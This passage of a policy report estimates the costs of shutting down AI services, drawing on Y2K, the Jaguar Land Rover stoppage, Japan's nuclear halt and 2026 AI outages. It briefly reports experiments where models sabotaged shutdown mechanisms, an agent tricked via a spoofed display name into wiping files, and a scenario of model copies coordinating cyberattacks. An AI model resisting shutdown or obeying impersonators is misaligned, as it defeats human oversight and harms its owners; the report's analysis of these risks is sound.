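The Japanese figures depend on whom the researchers count. When Matsubara and colleagues excluded everyone who said they would not use the service, people were willing to pay about 10 percent less to avoid an announced outage than a sudden one (501.1 yen per kilowatt-hour against 559.9). When they included people who said a two-hour outage wouldn't trouble them, and treated them as unwilling to pay even the lowest price, the difference was 56 percent. Some of the difference may come from the earthquake, since people might worry more about losing power after an earthquake than in a scheduled blackout, even with the same warning.

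Both surveys asked about hypothetical outages and payments, and such answers don't always reflect how much harm an outage does. In Texas, households that had longer blackouts during the February 2021 winter storm were later willing to pay less for reliable power than households that had shorter ones or none. The surveys also covered only homes. A family with a day's warning can charge its phones and buy candles but can do little else, so a second day of warning may add little. A company preparing to lose AI could keep making useful preparations for months.

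Surprisingly, generator owners in California offered an average of $122 a month to avoid the outages, while households with no backup power offered $50. Gorman and Callaway suggest that owners may have imagined their generators failing too, or may have been thinking of the appliances that a generator can't run. People who badly need electricity are probably also more likely to buy a generator. Comparing companies with and without an AI fallback could be misleading for the same reason. If the companies that depend most on AI are the ones that prepare, they may report larger losses even though their fallbacks work.

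Together, the surveys suggest that short notice would most likely reduce losses by a tenth or a fifth. In the invented example, notice cut the first day's loss from 90 to 50, or 44 percent. A reduction that large would take much longer notice and a lot of work.

### The year 2000 date problem

The year 2000 problem is the best-known case of large-scale preparation. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have read "00" as 1900 and miscalculated ages, interest and expiry dates. Organisations knew the deadline years ahead, and nobody could postpone it. The US Department of Commerce put American spending on repairs at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

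Very little failed. Power stayed on, banks opened and planes flew. The Pentagon did lose the ability to process data from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and then relied on a backup procedure. In Sheffield, a hospital laboratory's computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months, and more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

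Many people took this as proof that the preparation had worked. Sceptics replied that countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less, and many small businesses had done almost nothing, yet they also had few failures.

The objection has some force, but countries that started late used much of the same commercial software as everyone else, and its makers had already fixed it for their American and British customers. Some of these countries also ran fewer essential services on computers. Still, many of the remaining faults were probably small enough to fix after they appeared, in which case a good part of the $100 billion was unnecessary. The lack of disasters is consistent with both repairs that prevented serious failures and heavy overspending, so it can't show how much of the spending was needed.

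The case is even weaker evidence about an AI shutdown, because the preparation consisted mostly of repairs that kept computers running. Organisations also wrote plans for working without them, but hardly anyone had to use those plans. The first step, in which companies searched all their software to find out what depended on dates, carries over best. The fixed deadline also helped, whereas companies might put off preparing for an AI shutdown if they expected the government to delay or cancel it.

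### Safe fallback

Customers would have less to prepare if the developer kept a replacement ready. In a proposal called safe fallback, a developer that discovers a dangerous model switches it off and sends its traffic to a weaker but more trustworthy model, or to software without AI, until the danger has passed. Under the proposal, regulators would require such arrangements, as they require hospitals to have backup power. The AI Kill Switch Act lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures officials should consider requiring.

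The proposal's main example, written before GPT-5 existed, imagines a company that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to watch its network for attacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are working together to launch a cyberattack. It sends a fallback notice to every customer that uses the model for cyberdefence and immediately redirects their requests to GPT-4, reformatting the instructions to suit the older model. OpenAI also makes its systems quicker to flag jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and the company puts human security experts on call. If the threat seems wide enough, OpenAI moves other GPT-5 traffic as well. It returns GPT-5 to service once it has stopped the attack, understood it and fixed the cause. OpenAI and its customers have worked out and tested all of this beforehand, so it can happen with almost no notice.

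Some of the technology needed for a fallback to weaker models already exists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used filters to send requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. This shows that a developer can switch models during normal service, although redirecting selected requests is easier than redirecting all of them at once.

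Cyberdefence is a difficult job to give to a weaker model, however. If copies of GPT-5 really are attacking, the company has to face its strongest attacker without its best defender. Human experts are supposed to compensate, but there may not be enough of them if thousands of customers need help in the same hour.

The older model may also share the flaw. Developers often build successive models with similar data and methods, so a jailbreak that works on one may work on its predecessor. People might trust GPT-4 because it is too weak to plan a serious attack, but that weakness may also keep it from noticing one. Someone would have to test for both problems in advance, for each job the model might take over.

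Falling back to an older model also requires enough servers to run it. A developer that has switched off its main model can reuse the same servers, but only if it has practised doing so quickly. The older model must also still be available. Developers regularly retire old models, partly because keeping them available ties up expensive hardware, so a customer's plan may name a model that was retired a year ago. Keeping an older model ready costs the developer money, while much of the benefit goes to the public, which is a reason for regulators to require it.

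An attacker could also forge a fallback notice to weaken a company's defences. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger took command of an AI agent by changing his display name to the owner's. The agent then followed his orders to wipe its files, give up its administrative privileges and switch itself off. The developer and its customers would need a way to verify a notice without relying on the AI they are about to switch off.

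### Moving work to another model

Without a fallback from the developer, a company would have to move its work elsewhere on its own. It could easily keep some of what it has built. Johnny Yu of IDC tells ITPro that companies can store their own copies of prompts (the instructions they give the model) and outputs, and keep a log of changes to their code. They can also keep the documents that the model searches for answers, if those are stored on their own systems.

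As far as Yu knows, a company can't simply transfer its login credentials or the state of an existing conversation to another model. The insurer could paste the text of an old conversation into a new model, but it would still have to set up new accounts and decide again which of its systems the new model may access. For an agent, this setup can be most of the work of switching, because the agent may have separate accounts for email, payments and customer records.

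Prompts copied exactly to a new model can still produce different results, since the insurer's staff will have adjusted them to suit the old one. Yu notes that even a single model doesn't always give the same answer to the same input, and recommends checking an AI system's outputs after any recovery. For fraud detection, the insurer could run both models on the same thousand past claims and compare the results. It can only do that while the old model is still running, unless it has saved the old model's answers.

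### When there is no warning

Some deliberate shutdowns have come with little or no warning, although people often assume there would be some. The order to ground the 737 MAX gave airlines no time to prepare, and Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5. California's power companies have also partly moved away from giving notice. In 2021 one of them, PG&E, began making its circuit breakers more sensitive, so that they cut the power as soon as something such as a branch touches a line. This prevents fires but leaves no time to warn anyone, and Gorman and Callaway report that the use of these sensitive settings has since grown relative to announced shutoffs.

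An AI emergency could be similar. If a model is helping with an attack, giving notice before shutting it down lets the attack continue for longer. The model might also learn of the shutdown and act to prevent it. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. He stresses that the tests were artificial and show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Still, officials who feared sabotage would have a reason to keep their plans quiet.

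Notice also gives people time to move things out of reach. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. According to research that Perez cites, rigs left the Gulf, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. This is only a loose parallel, because the rigs left after the halt was ordered and moving them was legal. But a model is a set of files, which people can copy much faster than they can move a rig, and without giving up the original.

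Longer notice would therefore reduce the harm to users but increase the risk that copies survive. This trade-off is most severe for open-weight models, because anyone can download them during the notice period. A developer that holds the only copies of a model could lock down the files first, then tell customers, and switch off the service last. That order protects against copying and still gives customers some time to prepare, provided the danger doesn't require an immediate shutdown.

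Companies can also prepare before anyone announces a shutdown date. Hospitals test their generators when no blackout is expected, and an insurer could similarly switch off its AI for a morning every few months. Regular practice would reduce its losses in an emergency shutdown without alerting anyone who wanted to copy the model. The fallback would also help in ordinary outages, so the insurer would have a reason to pay for it even if it thought a shutdown would never happen.

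## A few hours off compared with an indefinite stop

An insurer that switches off its AI for a morning learns only how its staff manage for that long, because they can leave the difficult claims until the AI is back in the afternoon. In the third week of an indefinite shutdown, those claims would still be waiting, along with the difficult ones that had arrived since. By the sixth month, the company might have hired enough people to clear them. A day without AI would cost the insurer a different amount at each of these stages, and the morning's test would have measured only the first.

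### Why the cost of a day changes

Several kinds of harm grow as a stop goes on. Companies use up their stocks first, including finished work, so a marketing department with next month's advertisements ready loses nothing until next month. A firm that loses its income can pay wages from savings for some weeks, but then it has to borrow and later dismiss people. Staff will often work late for a few days to cover a gap, but few can keep it up for three months. Postponed work also reaches its deadline eventually.

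Catching up also gets harder the longer an outage lasts, so some of the work that a short outage would mostly delay is lost. Suppose a business can work at 120 percent of its normal rate when it has to. It can make up for one lost day in five days, and its customers may never notice. Making up for five lost weeks takes 25 weeks, and by then some customers will have gone elsewhere.

Other costs fall because people learn to do without the service. The insurer can retrain its clerks to assess claims, hire more of them, and simplify its rules so that small claims need hardly any assessment. These changes raise the share replaced in the loss formula, but they take weeks or months, and at first the company pays for retraining while still losing as much as before. The daily cost therefore probably climbs and later declines, though the timing must vary a lot between trades, since a hospital can run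 out of slack in hours and a law firm perhaps in weeks.

However, the insurer's daily loss can also fall because customers have left, which shrinks its backlog, or because it has gone bankrupt and no longer records losses.

An outage of a few hours ends before postponed work falls due or organizations hire people to do the system's work. Most of the hospital disruptions that researchers timed after the CrowdStrike crash ended within six hours, too soon for a hospital to hire extra clerks. Even the 19 days without Claude Fable 5 in 2026 were probably too short for much hiring, although some postponed work must have fallen due.

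### Five weeks without production at Jaguar Land Rover

A stoppage at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shows what happens between the first day and the third month. In late August 2025 attackers got into JLR's computer systems. The company shut down its IT, and production stopped at its factories around the world, including three in Britain. The British lines were stopped for about five weeks, until JLR announced a limited restart on 8 October.

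The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents by their cost and reach, estimated the loss to the British economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. The loss estimate comes from a model, because the Centre had no confirmed data from inside JLR. It used the company's published accounts and sales, supplier data, industry benchmarks and conversations with people in the industry, and acknowledged that some of what they said was anecdotal.

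With the lines stopped, JLR made nearly 5,000 fewer cars a week in Britain, which the Centre valued at £108 million a week in fixed costs and lost profit. It assumed that output rose in a straight line from 8 October to full production in early January 2026. It added the cost of rebuilding JLR's IT and the losses of suppliers and dealers, but left out JLR's factories and suppliers abroad.

On these assumptions, JLR lost more during the recovery than during the stoppage. Five weeks at £108 million a week come to £540 million. A steady climb back over the next 13 weeks loses half of normal output on average, equal to another six and a half weeks of standstill, or about £700 million. The Centre expected JLR to run at 120 percent for three months afterwards, but that would win back less than three weeks of output. Counting only the days of complete standstill would therefore miss about half of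 the loss. Recovery can also be slow when no attack caused the stoppage. The Centre noted that JLR had needed several weeks to return to full production after its COVID shutdowns.

The Centre used the same £108 million for the first week as for the fifth, so its estimate doesn't show that a day costs more as a stop goes on. The suppliers' troubles are better evidence. JLR buys directly from nearly a thousand companies, which buy from thousands more. These companies lost their orders, and many also had to wait for money JLR already owed them. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), from late September, describes a backlog of supplier payments the company was only then beginning to clear.

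About three weeks into the stoppage, on 19 September, the carmakers' trade association held an extraordinary meeting of its parts suppliers with the government, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Joint statement on government-industry supplier meeting regarding Jaguar Land Rover cyber incident*. By October the Cyber Monitoring Centre knew of suppliers that had cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one that had taken out a loan backed by personal assets. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* reports that the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. JLR (2025) announced a financing scheme to pay suppliers early when it announced the restart.

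A supplier with a month's wages in the bank can ignore one lost day, but not 25 in a row. The Centre assumed that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. If several had failed, JLR might have been short of parts long after its own computers were working, and the total would have been higher.

JLR's later accounts don't show how much the attack cost. Production was back to normal in the first three months of 2026, but revenue for the full financial year fell 21 percent to £22.9 billion. JLR was also phasing out old models, facing American tariffs and competing in a harder Chinese market, so the attack caused only part of that fall.

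An emergency shutdown of AI could resemble this case. It would come suddenly, and somebody would have chosen it to prevent something worse, just as JLR apparently switched off systems to keep the attackers from reaching them. It could also hurt companies that had never used the AI, as JLR's stoppage hurt parts makers whose own computers were fine. But JLR lost its ordering, invoicing and production systems together, far more than most companies would lose with an AI service. Its competitors also kept making cars, so buyers had substitutes, and everyone expected JLR to recover.

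### What "indefinite" adds to "long"

That last expectation affected what suppliers did. Some banked hours, meaning staff stay at home now and owe the company extra shifts later. This makes sense only if the work returns. JLR's suppliers didn't know when it would, but had good reason to think it was weeks or months away. If they had thought JLR might never build another car, they would have had to look for other customers or close, even though each day without orders would have cost them just as much.

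The same choice can be worked out with invented figures for the insurer. Say it loses $10,000 a day without its AI. For $600,000 it could rebuild its claims handling around people and simpler software, after which it would lose only $4,000 a day. Rebuilding would save $6,000 a day and so pay for itself in 100 days. (To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the rebuilding itself takes no time.)

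| What the insurer does (invented figures) | Total cost if the AI returns after 30 days | Total cost if it returns after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Waits throughout | $300,000 | $3,650,000 |
| Rebuilds on the first day | $720,000 | $2,060,000 |
| Waits 100 days, then rebuilds | $300,000 | $2,660,000 |

The insurer should wait if it knows that the AI will return in 30 days, and rebuild at once if it knows that the AI will be off for a year. With no date, it can't be sure that either is right. Waiting 100 days and then rebuilding is a sensible compromise, because it never costs more than $600,000 above the best choice in hindsight. Computer scientists call this kind of decision the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide each day whether to rent skis or buy a pair, without knowing how many more days she will ski.

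In the table, the insurer loses the most when it waits all year because it always expects the AI back soon. That could easily happen if officials renewed a shutdown one month at a time. Each extension would look too short to justify rebuilding, and after twelve of them the insurer would have lost $1.59 million more than if it had rebuilt on the first day. A government that intended to keep AI off for at least a year could spare users some of these losses by saying so at the start, even if it couldn't give a return date.

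A bank may well lend to a supplier whose customer will be back in November, since the loan covers a gap. It has much less reason to lend to a company whose main activity may never resume. A company can therefore run out of cash sooner during an indefinite stop than during one with a known end, even if both last equally long.

Nearly all users wait out an outage of a few hours, so outage records can't show how people would make these choices. Even if the $10,000 a day is accurate, it can't be used to estimate what rebuilding would cost or how many companies would try it.

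### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Every nuclear power operator in Japan went through a shutdown with no fixed end. Before the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, nuclear power stations generated about a third of the country's electricity. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, most reactors elsewhere in Japan went offline one at a time for routine inspections and then stayed off.

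The last reactor running, at Tomari on the northern island of Hokkaido, stopped in May 2012. Two reactors at Ōi restarted that summer and stopped again in September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear power until a reactor at Sendai restarted on 11 August 2015. By November 2024, 13 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident were running, and in 2025 nuclear power supplied 9 percent of the country's electricity. Tomari was still off in the autumn of 2026, more than 14 years after it stopped.

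Like the insurer, the operators had to decide whether to wait or give up. They upgraded some reactors in the hope of a restart and abandoned others, and 24 are now being dismantled or due to be. A reactor that was ready to run in 2011 may no longer exist, so lifting the stop could not bring the old fleet back.

Japanese power companies replaced the lost nuclear power mostly by burning more imported gas, coal and oil, and electricity became more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that households used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. It estimated that these additional deaths outnumbered those from the Fukushima accident.

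Their summary for the Cato Institute estimates that the evacuation after the accident caused 1,232 deaths and projects another 130 from radiation, although nobody had yet attributed a death directly to radiation. They calculate that deaths from higher electricity prices probably passed that total within four years, if their estimates hold for the whole country. They add that prices stayed high after the period they studied, so the deaths would have continued.

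The link from prices to cold-weather deaths is plausible, but the comparison with the accident is weaker because it depends on extending the estimates to places outside the study. It is also the wrong comparison for deciding whether to switch reactors off, because no shutdown could undo the accident. The relevant comparison is with the accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, which nobody can count. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about prices and deaths but drops the comparison. The industry outlet World Nuclear News had reported the 2019 paper under the headline *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, a broader verdict than a count of deaths can support.

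Burning more fossil fuel also pollutes the air, and deaths from that pollution would add to those from cold homes. But the deaths that Neidell and colleagues estimated resulted from higher household bills, so a government could have prevented some of them by paying for poor and elderly people's heating, with the reactors still off.

No short outage could have revealed this kind of harm. People notice a blackout at once, but in Japan the lights stayed on and the harm came through higher bills every winter. An AI shutdown might have similar slow effects, for instance if medical advice or legal help became more expensive and people went without.

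Japan's nuclear shutdown is one of the closest past examples to a coordinated halt to the most capable AI that lasts until someone judges it safe to resume. It covered every provider, it had no end date, and the companies that owned the technology wanted it back while much of the public was wary. But nuclear power is unusually easy to replace. A refrigerator runs equally well on electricity from gas, and Japan already had fossil-fuel plants that could generate more. Users didn't have to learn anything new. If every AI provider stopped, users would have no such ready replacement, so the daily loss could be larger relative to the value of the service. On the other hand, people could drop some of the work they now give to AI much more easily than they could go without heating.

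### Whether switching off restores the old way of working

Society managed without today's AI a few years ago, but switching it off would not necessarily return everyone to the way they worked then. Some of the best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

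Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on automatically for some days and off for others, so the team could compare examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

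The study was observational, so something other than the AI, such as a heavier workload, may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a period of similar length. Hurried doctors may have looked less carefully, but the team had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

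The results with the AI switched on are also ambiguous. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than before they had the software, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The AI may have made up for only half of the skill the doctors had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute the word "deskilling". They argue that doctors who have a reliable tool for one part of a task practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, and they recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs rigorous trials.

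Two later studies found no decline. One of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors working without AI kept up their detection rate, and those who had been good at finding adenomas got better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but cautions that the research team included developers of the software.

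*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, offers a less comfortable reading of the Japanese data. Doctors found large adenomas more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The patients were not randomised, so the difference could have another explanation. If the letter's explanation is right, switching this particular AI off would do patients no harm and might help them, regardless of any change in the doctors' skills.

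The other study comes closest to a shutdown, because the doctors lost the AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before the AI.

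The study could still have missed a modest loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which may have hidden some decline, and a few of them did only 14 to 25 examinations after the AI was gone. But the confidence intervals largely rule out a drop as large as the Polish one, although the comparison is uncertain because the two results use different measures of detection.

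Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the results. When the researchers tested the Polish doctors without AI, those doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Relying on AI may make people less attentive while they have it, and the effect may fade once it is gone. If so, people would perform worst during an outage, when they are still used to relying on the service, and their performance that day would overstate how badly they would do after months without it.

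This may not hold for every job. These doctors had all learned to do colonoscopies without AI, and the software only marked things on a screen, so they still steered the camera and looked for themselves every working day. A programmer who has AI write whole programs gets much less practice, and the student in the diary study who had never coded without ChatGPT has no earlier way of working to go back to.

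The old way of working also needs enough staff, not just skilled staff. If the insurer has used AI to cut its claims team from 50 people to 20, switching the AI off leaves 20 people to do the work of 50.

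## One vendor down compared with every provider down

An insurer with 20 people to do the work of 50 can send claims to another vendor's model if only its own AI vendor has failed. It could not do this if every provider stopped at once. The harm from an outage at one vendor therefore understates the harm from a wider shutdown, by an amount that depends largely on how much of the work users managed to move.

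### Where the work goes when one vendor fails

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails can switch to another within a minute. A company needs longer to switch, unless it already has an account with a second provider and has tested its prompts there.

A service that fails in one place may also still be running elsewhere. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers disrupted network traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI began shifting traffic away from that region about an hour later (OpenAI, 2026). Full recovery still took nearly seven hours, partly because the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks started dropping traffic in other regions too.

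Customers can get some models through several companies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) concerns Claude, which Anthropic sells directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that offer models from many developers. A fault in Anthropic's own website does not necessarily affect someone who uses Claude through Amazon.

Many people wait out an outage, which is reasonable when most end the same day. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the companies' published uptime that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours over 90 days and Claude's website for about 13.

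A deliberate shutdown of one model would leave users fewer of these options. The developer would presumably have to switch the model off in every region and through every reseller, and waiting would be pointless if nobody planned to bring it back. But competitors' models would still be running, and they are probably the most important substitute.

### Why the last provider costs more than the first

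Suppose that four AI providers each do 100 units of work a day, and each has room for 40 more. Work that moves to another provider keeps 90 percent of its value, because the new model is less familiar. Work that finds no room is lost. (All of these figures are invented, and the example leaves out fallbacks such as manual work.)

| Providers stopped | Work displaced | Room at the others | Daily loss | Added by the latest stop |
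|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 80 | 128 | 118 |
| 3 | 300 | 40 | 264 | 136 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 136 |

When one provider stops, the others can absorb all of its work, and users lose only 10 a day. When the fourth and last provider stops, users lose another 136 a day, because that ends both its own work and the work it had taken on from the others. Multiplying the first loss by four would predict a loss of 40 a day for a complete shutdown, a tenth of the real figure.

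Most of the increase comes with the second stop, when the remaining providers run out of spare capacity. In this example, a shutdown that covered half the market would do almost a third as much damage as a complete one. With more spare capacity, the increase would come later. Providers could also add servers during a long shutdown, but hardly within an afternoon.

The table assumes that a full provider turns away the extra work and keeps serving everyone else, but in practice it may fail. Software that gets no answer usually tries again, so one failed request can become several. Tauschek (2026) warns in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* that uncontrolled retries and automatic switching can overload a service just as it becomes the industry's backup. If that happened after the second stop in the example, the daily loss would rise to 400, even with two providers still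 nominally open.

OpenAI had a small-scale version of this problem on 14 July 2026. According to the company, a configuration change sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity. This overloaded the servers, and people could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. OpenAI's own change caused this overload, but users arriving from a failed competitor could strain servers in the same way.

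Tauschek recommends limits on how fast software may send requests, queues for work that can wait, and "circuit breakers", which stop a program from calling a service that keeps failing. He also points out that a failed request from an agent can leave minutes of work and several changes unfinished, so moving it to another provider may mean starting again or repeating a payment.

### How failures are distributed among services

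The best public data on AI disruptions come from Ookla, a company that measures internet performance. It analysed 3.72 million American user reports of problems with four AI services and two cloud providers, submitted to the outage-reporting site Downdetector from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

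Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the four AI services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of those 51, Gemini for seven, Microsoft Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

On these figures, failures are concentrated in one service at a time, which would normally leave most people with a substitute. But the ranking partly reflects how Ookla counts. Claude had almost no reports until the middle of July 2025, because few people used it. Those months make up about 40 percent of the period and lower its median, so Claude could pass the threshold in 2026 with fewer reports than a service with a busier history would need. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, but it accounts for four of the five largest days recorded for any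 of the AI services, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

The data are counts of user reports, so they don't measure losses. A student who waits ten minutes and an online shop that can't process orders each add one report, and a program that automatically calls a model adds none. A rise in reports can also mean that more people use the service or know about Downdetector.

The totals also do not show how often two services failed together. Claude had disruptions on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, so even if failures were unrelated, about five of the other services' 12 disruption days should have coincided with one of Claude's.

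### Accidents that spread between competitors

People who think a planned shutdown would do more harm than accidental outages do often assume that accidents are local, affecting one company but not its rivals. The October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) started locally, in one region, Virginia, with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

Before a program can connect to a database, it has to look up the database's network address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The software that automatically updates these entries for AWS had a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The bug left the entry for DynamoDB in Virginia empty, so programs could no longer find the database. The failure spread to the systems that start new virtual computers, distribute traffic and check identities. According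 to Tauschek, backlogs slowed the recovery after DynamoDB had returned, and the whole failure lasted more than 14 hours.

An office that lost Slack messaging that day might have tried Zoom instead and found that it was having trouble too. The two companies compete for some of the same customers, but both depended on AWS, and a customer choosing between them would have had little reason to check for that.

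The dependency can be another step removed. In June 2025 Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company that carries and protects web traffic, also lost several products, including one for running AI models. Those products relied on a storage system that depended on an outside supplier, whose storage failed with Google Cloud. A customer that had bought from both Google and Cloudflare for safety could have lost both.

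In November 2025 Cloudflare had an accident similar to the CrowdStrike crash. A file used to detect automated visitors doubled in size and crashed the software that handles traffic. Having data centres all over the world didn't help, because Cloudflare distributed the file to all of them.

An accident at a shared supplier can reach all of its customers, including companies that compete with each other. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) quotes Ookla's lead analyst, Luke Kehoe, who says that companies using AI take on the risk of a failure at the AI provider in addition to the risk of a cloud failure. Good design can reduce the cloud risk. When an AWS storage service failed in 2017, Netflix stayed available because its engineers had built it to tolerate the loss of individual parts.

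### Three AI services fail on 3 September 2026

The closest thing so far to an accidental stop of several AI providers happened on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026. Times in the table are Pacific.

| Service | Trouble began | Company declared it over | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
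| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 7:43 | 9:55 | A "routing error", largely fixed by 8:17 |

The times come from company status pages and statements to WIRED. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that OpenAI's status page also recorded a later period of errors. Those errors kept OpenAI's incident open long after the routing fix. All three services were therefore disrupted at the same time for at least 34 minutes and perhaps for an hour and a half.

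Google's Gemini may have been the fourth service disrupted. Complaints and failed requests rose between about 7:45 and 8:15, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* treats the disruption as less firmly established because Google never acknowledged one.

Some evidence suggests that Claude and Grok failed for the same reason. The two services began to fail within seven minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is one of those partners. In May it agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for a reported $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explains that SpaceX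 had struggled to link the site to its other data centres.

However, SpaceXAI didn't name the partners it had affected or say what had gone wrong, and Anthropic didn't name an outside supplier. Anthropic also runs Claude on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic had all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running on other machines, and a fault that affected both would have to be in something the two sets of machines shared, such as power or a network connection.

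The link to ChatGPT is weaker. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports a theory from users on X that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and OpenAI's failure in July shows that such an error can overload servers without any new users. Extra traffic could still have made the damage worse. The complaints about Gemini fall in almost exactly the half hour of ChatGPT's routing error. ChatGPT's users may have gone to Gemini next, or frustrated people may have been reporting every AI service they could think of.

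The overlap was unusual, but it could also have been a coincidence. If ChatGPT's eight hours of downtime and Claude's 13 fell at random within 90 days, the two would be down together for just under three minutes on average. An overlap of 34 minutes would happen about once every three years. Real outages probably overlap more often than that, because traffic is heaviest and engineers make the most changes during working hours. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare reported no large failure that morning, and Tauschek found no public evidence that a single fault caused all the outages.

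Something similar happened on a smaller scale on 13 November, when Claude failed twice during Microsoft 365's long outage. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that Microsoft's failure broke Claude's connection to users' Microsoft email and calendars. Anthropic didn't attribute the wider Claude outages to Microsoft, so only part of the trouble had a known common cause.

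### What kept running on 3 September

According to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several developers, had problems on 3 September, which it blamed on the failures of Grok and Claude. Using several developers' models therefore didn't protect its users. The 340,000 reports in the title were Downdetector's worldwide count for ChatGPT, its largest in more than a year.

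Nobody has published a good estimate of how much harm the morning's outages did. The University of Iowa, in an undated notice that probably concerns the same outages, told staff and students to use other tools for critical tasks and said it had seen no direct effect on campus. The notice covers only one university early in the outage, and its IT department might not have known about every essay or program that was interrupted.

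Most kinds of AI were unaffected. Anthropic's first alert listed only three models, and Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had only a brief problem later in the morning. Gemini worked for many people throughout. A fault in Memphis or in OpenAI's routing couldn't affect a model on a company's own servers, a translation program on a phone, or a chatbot run from China. The AWS failure of the previous October was similarly limited to programs that depended on AWS.

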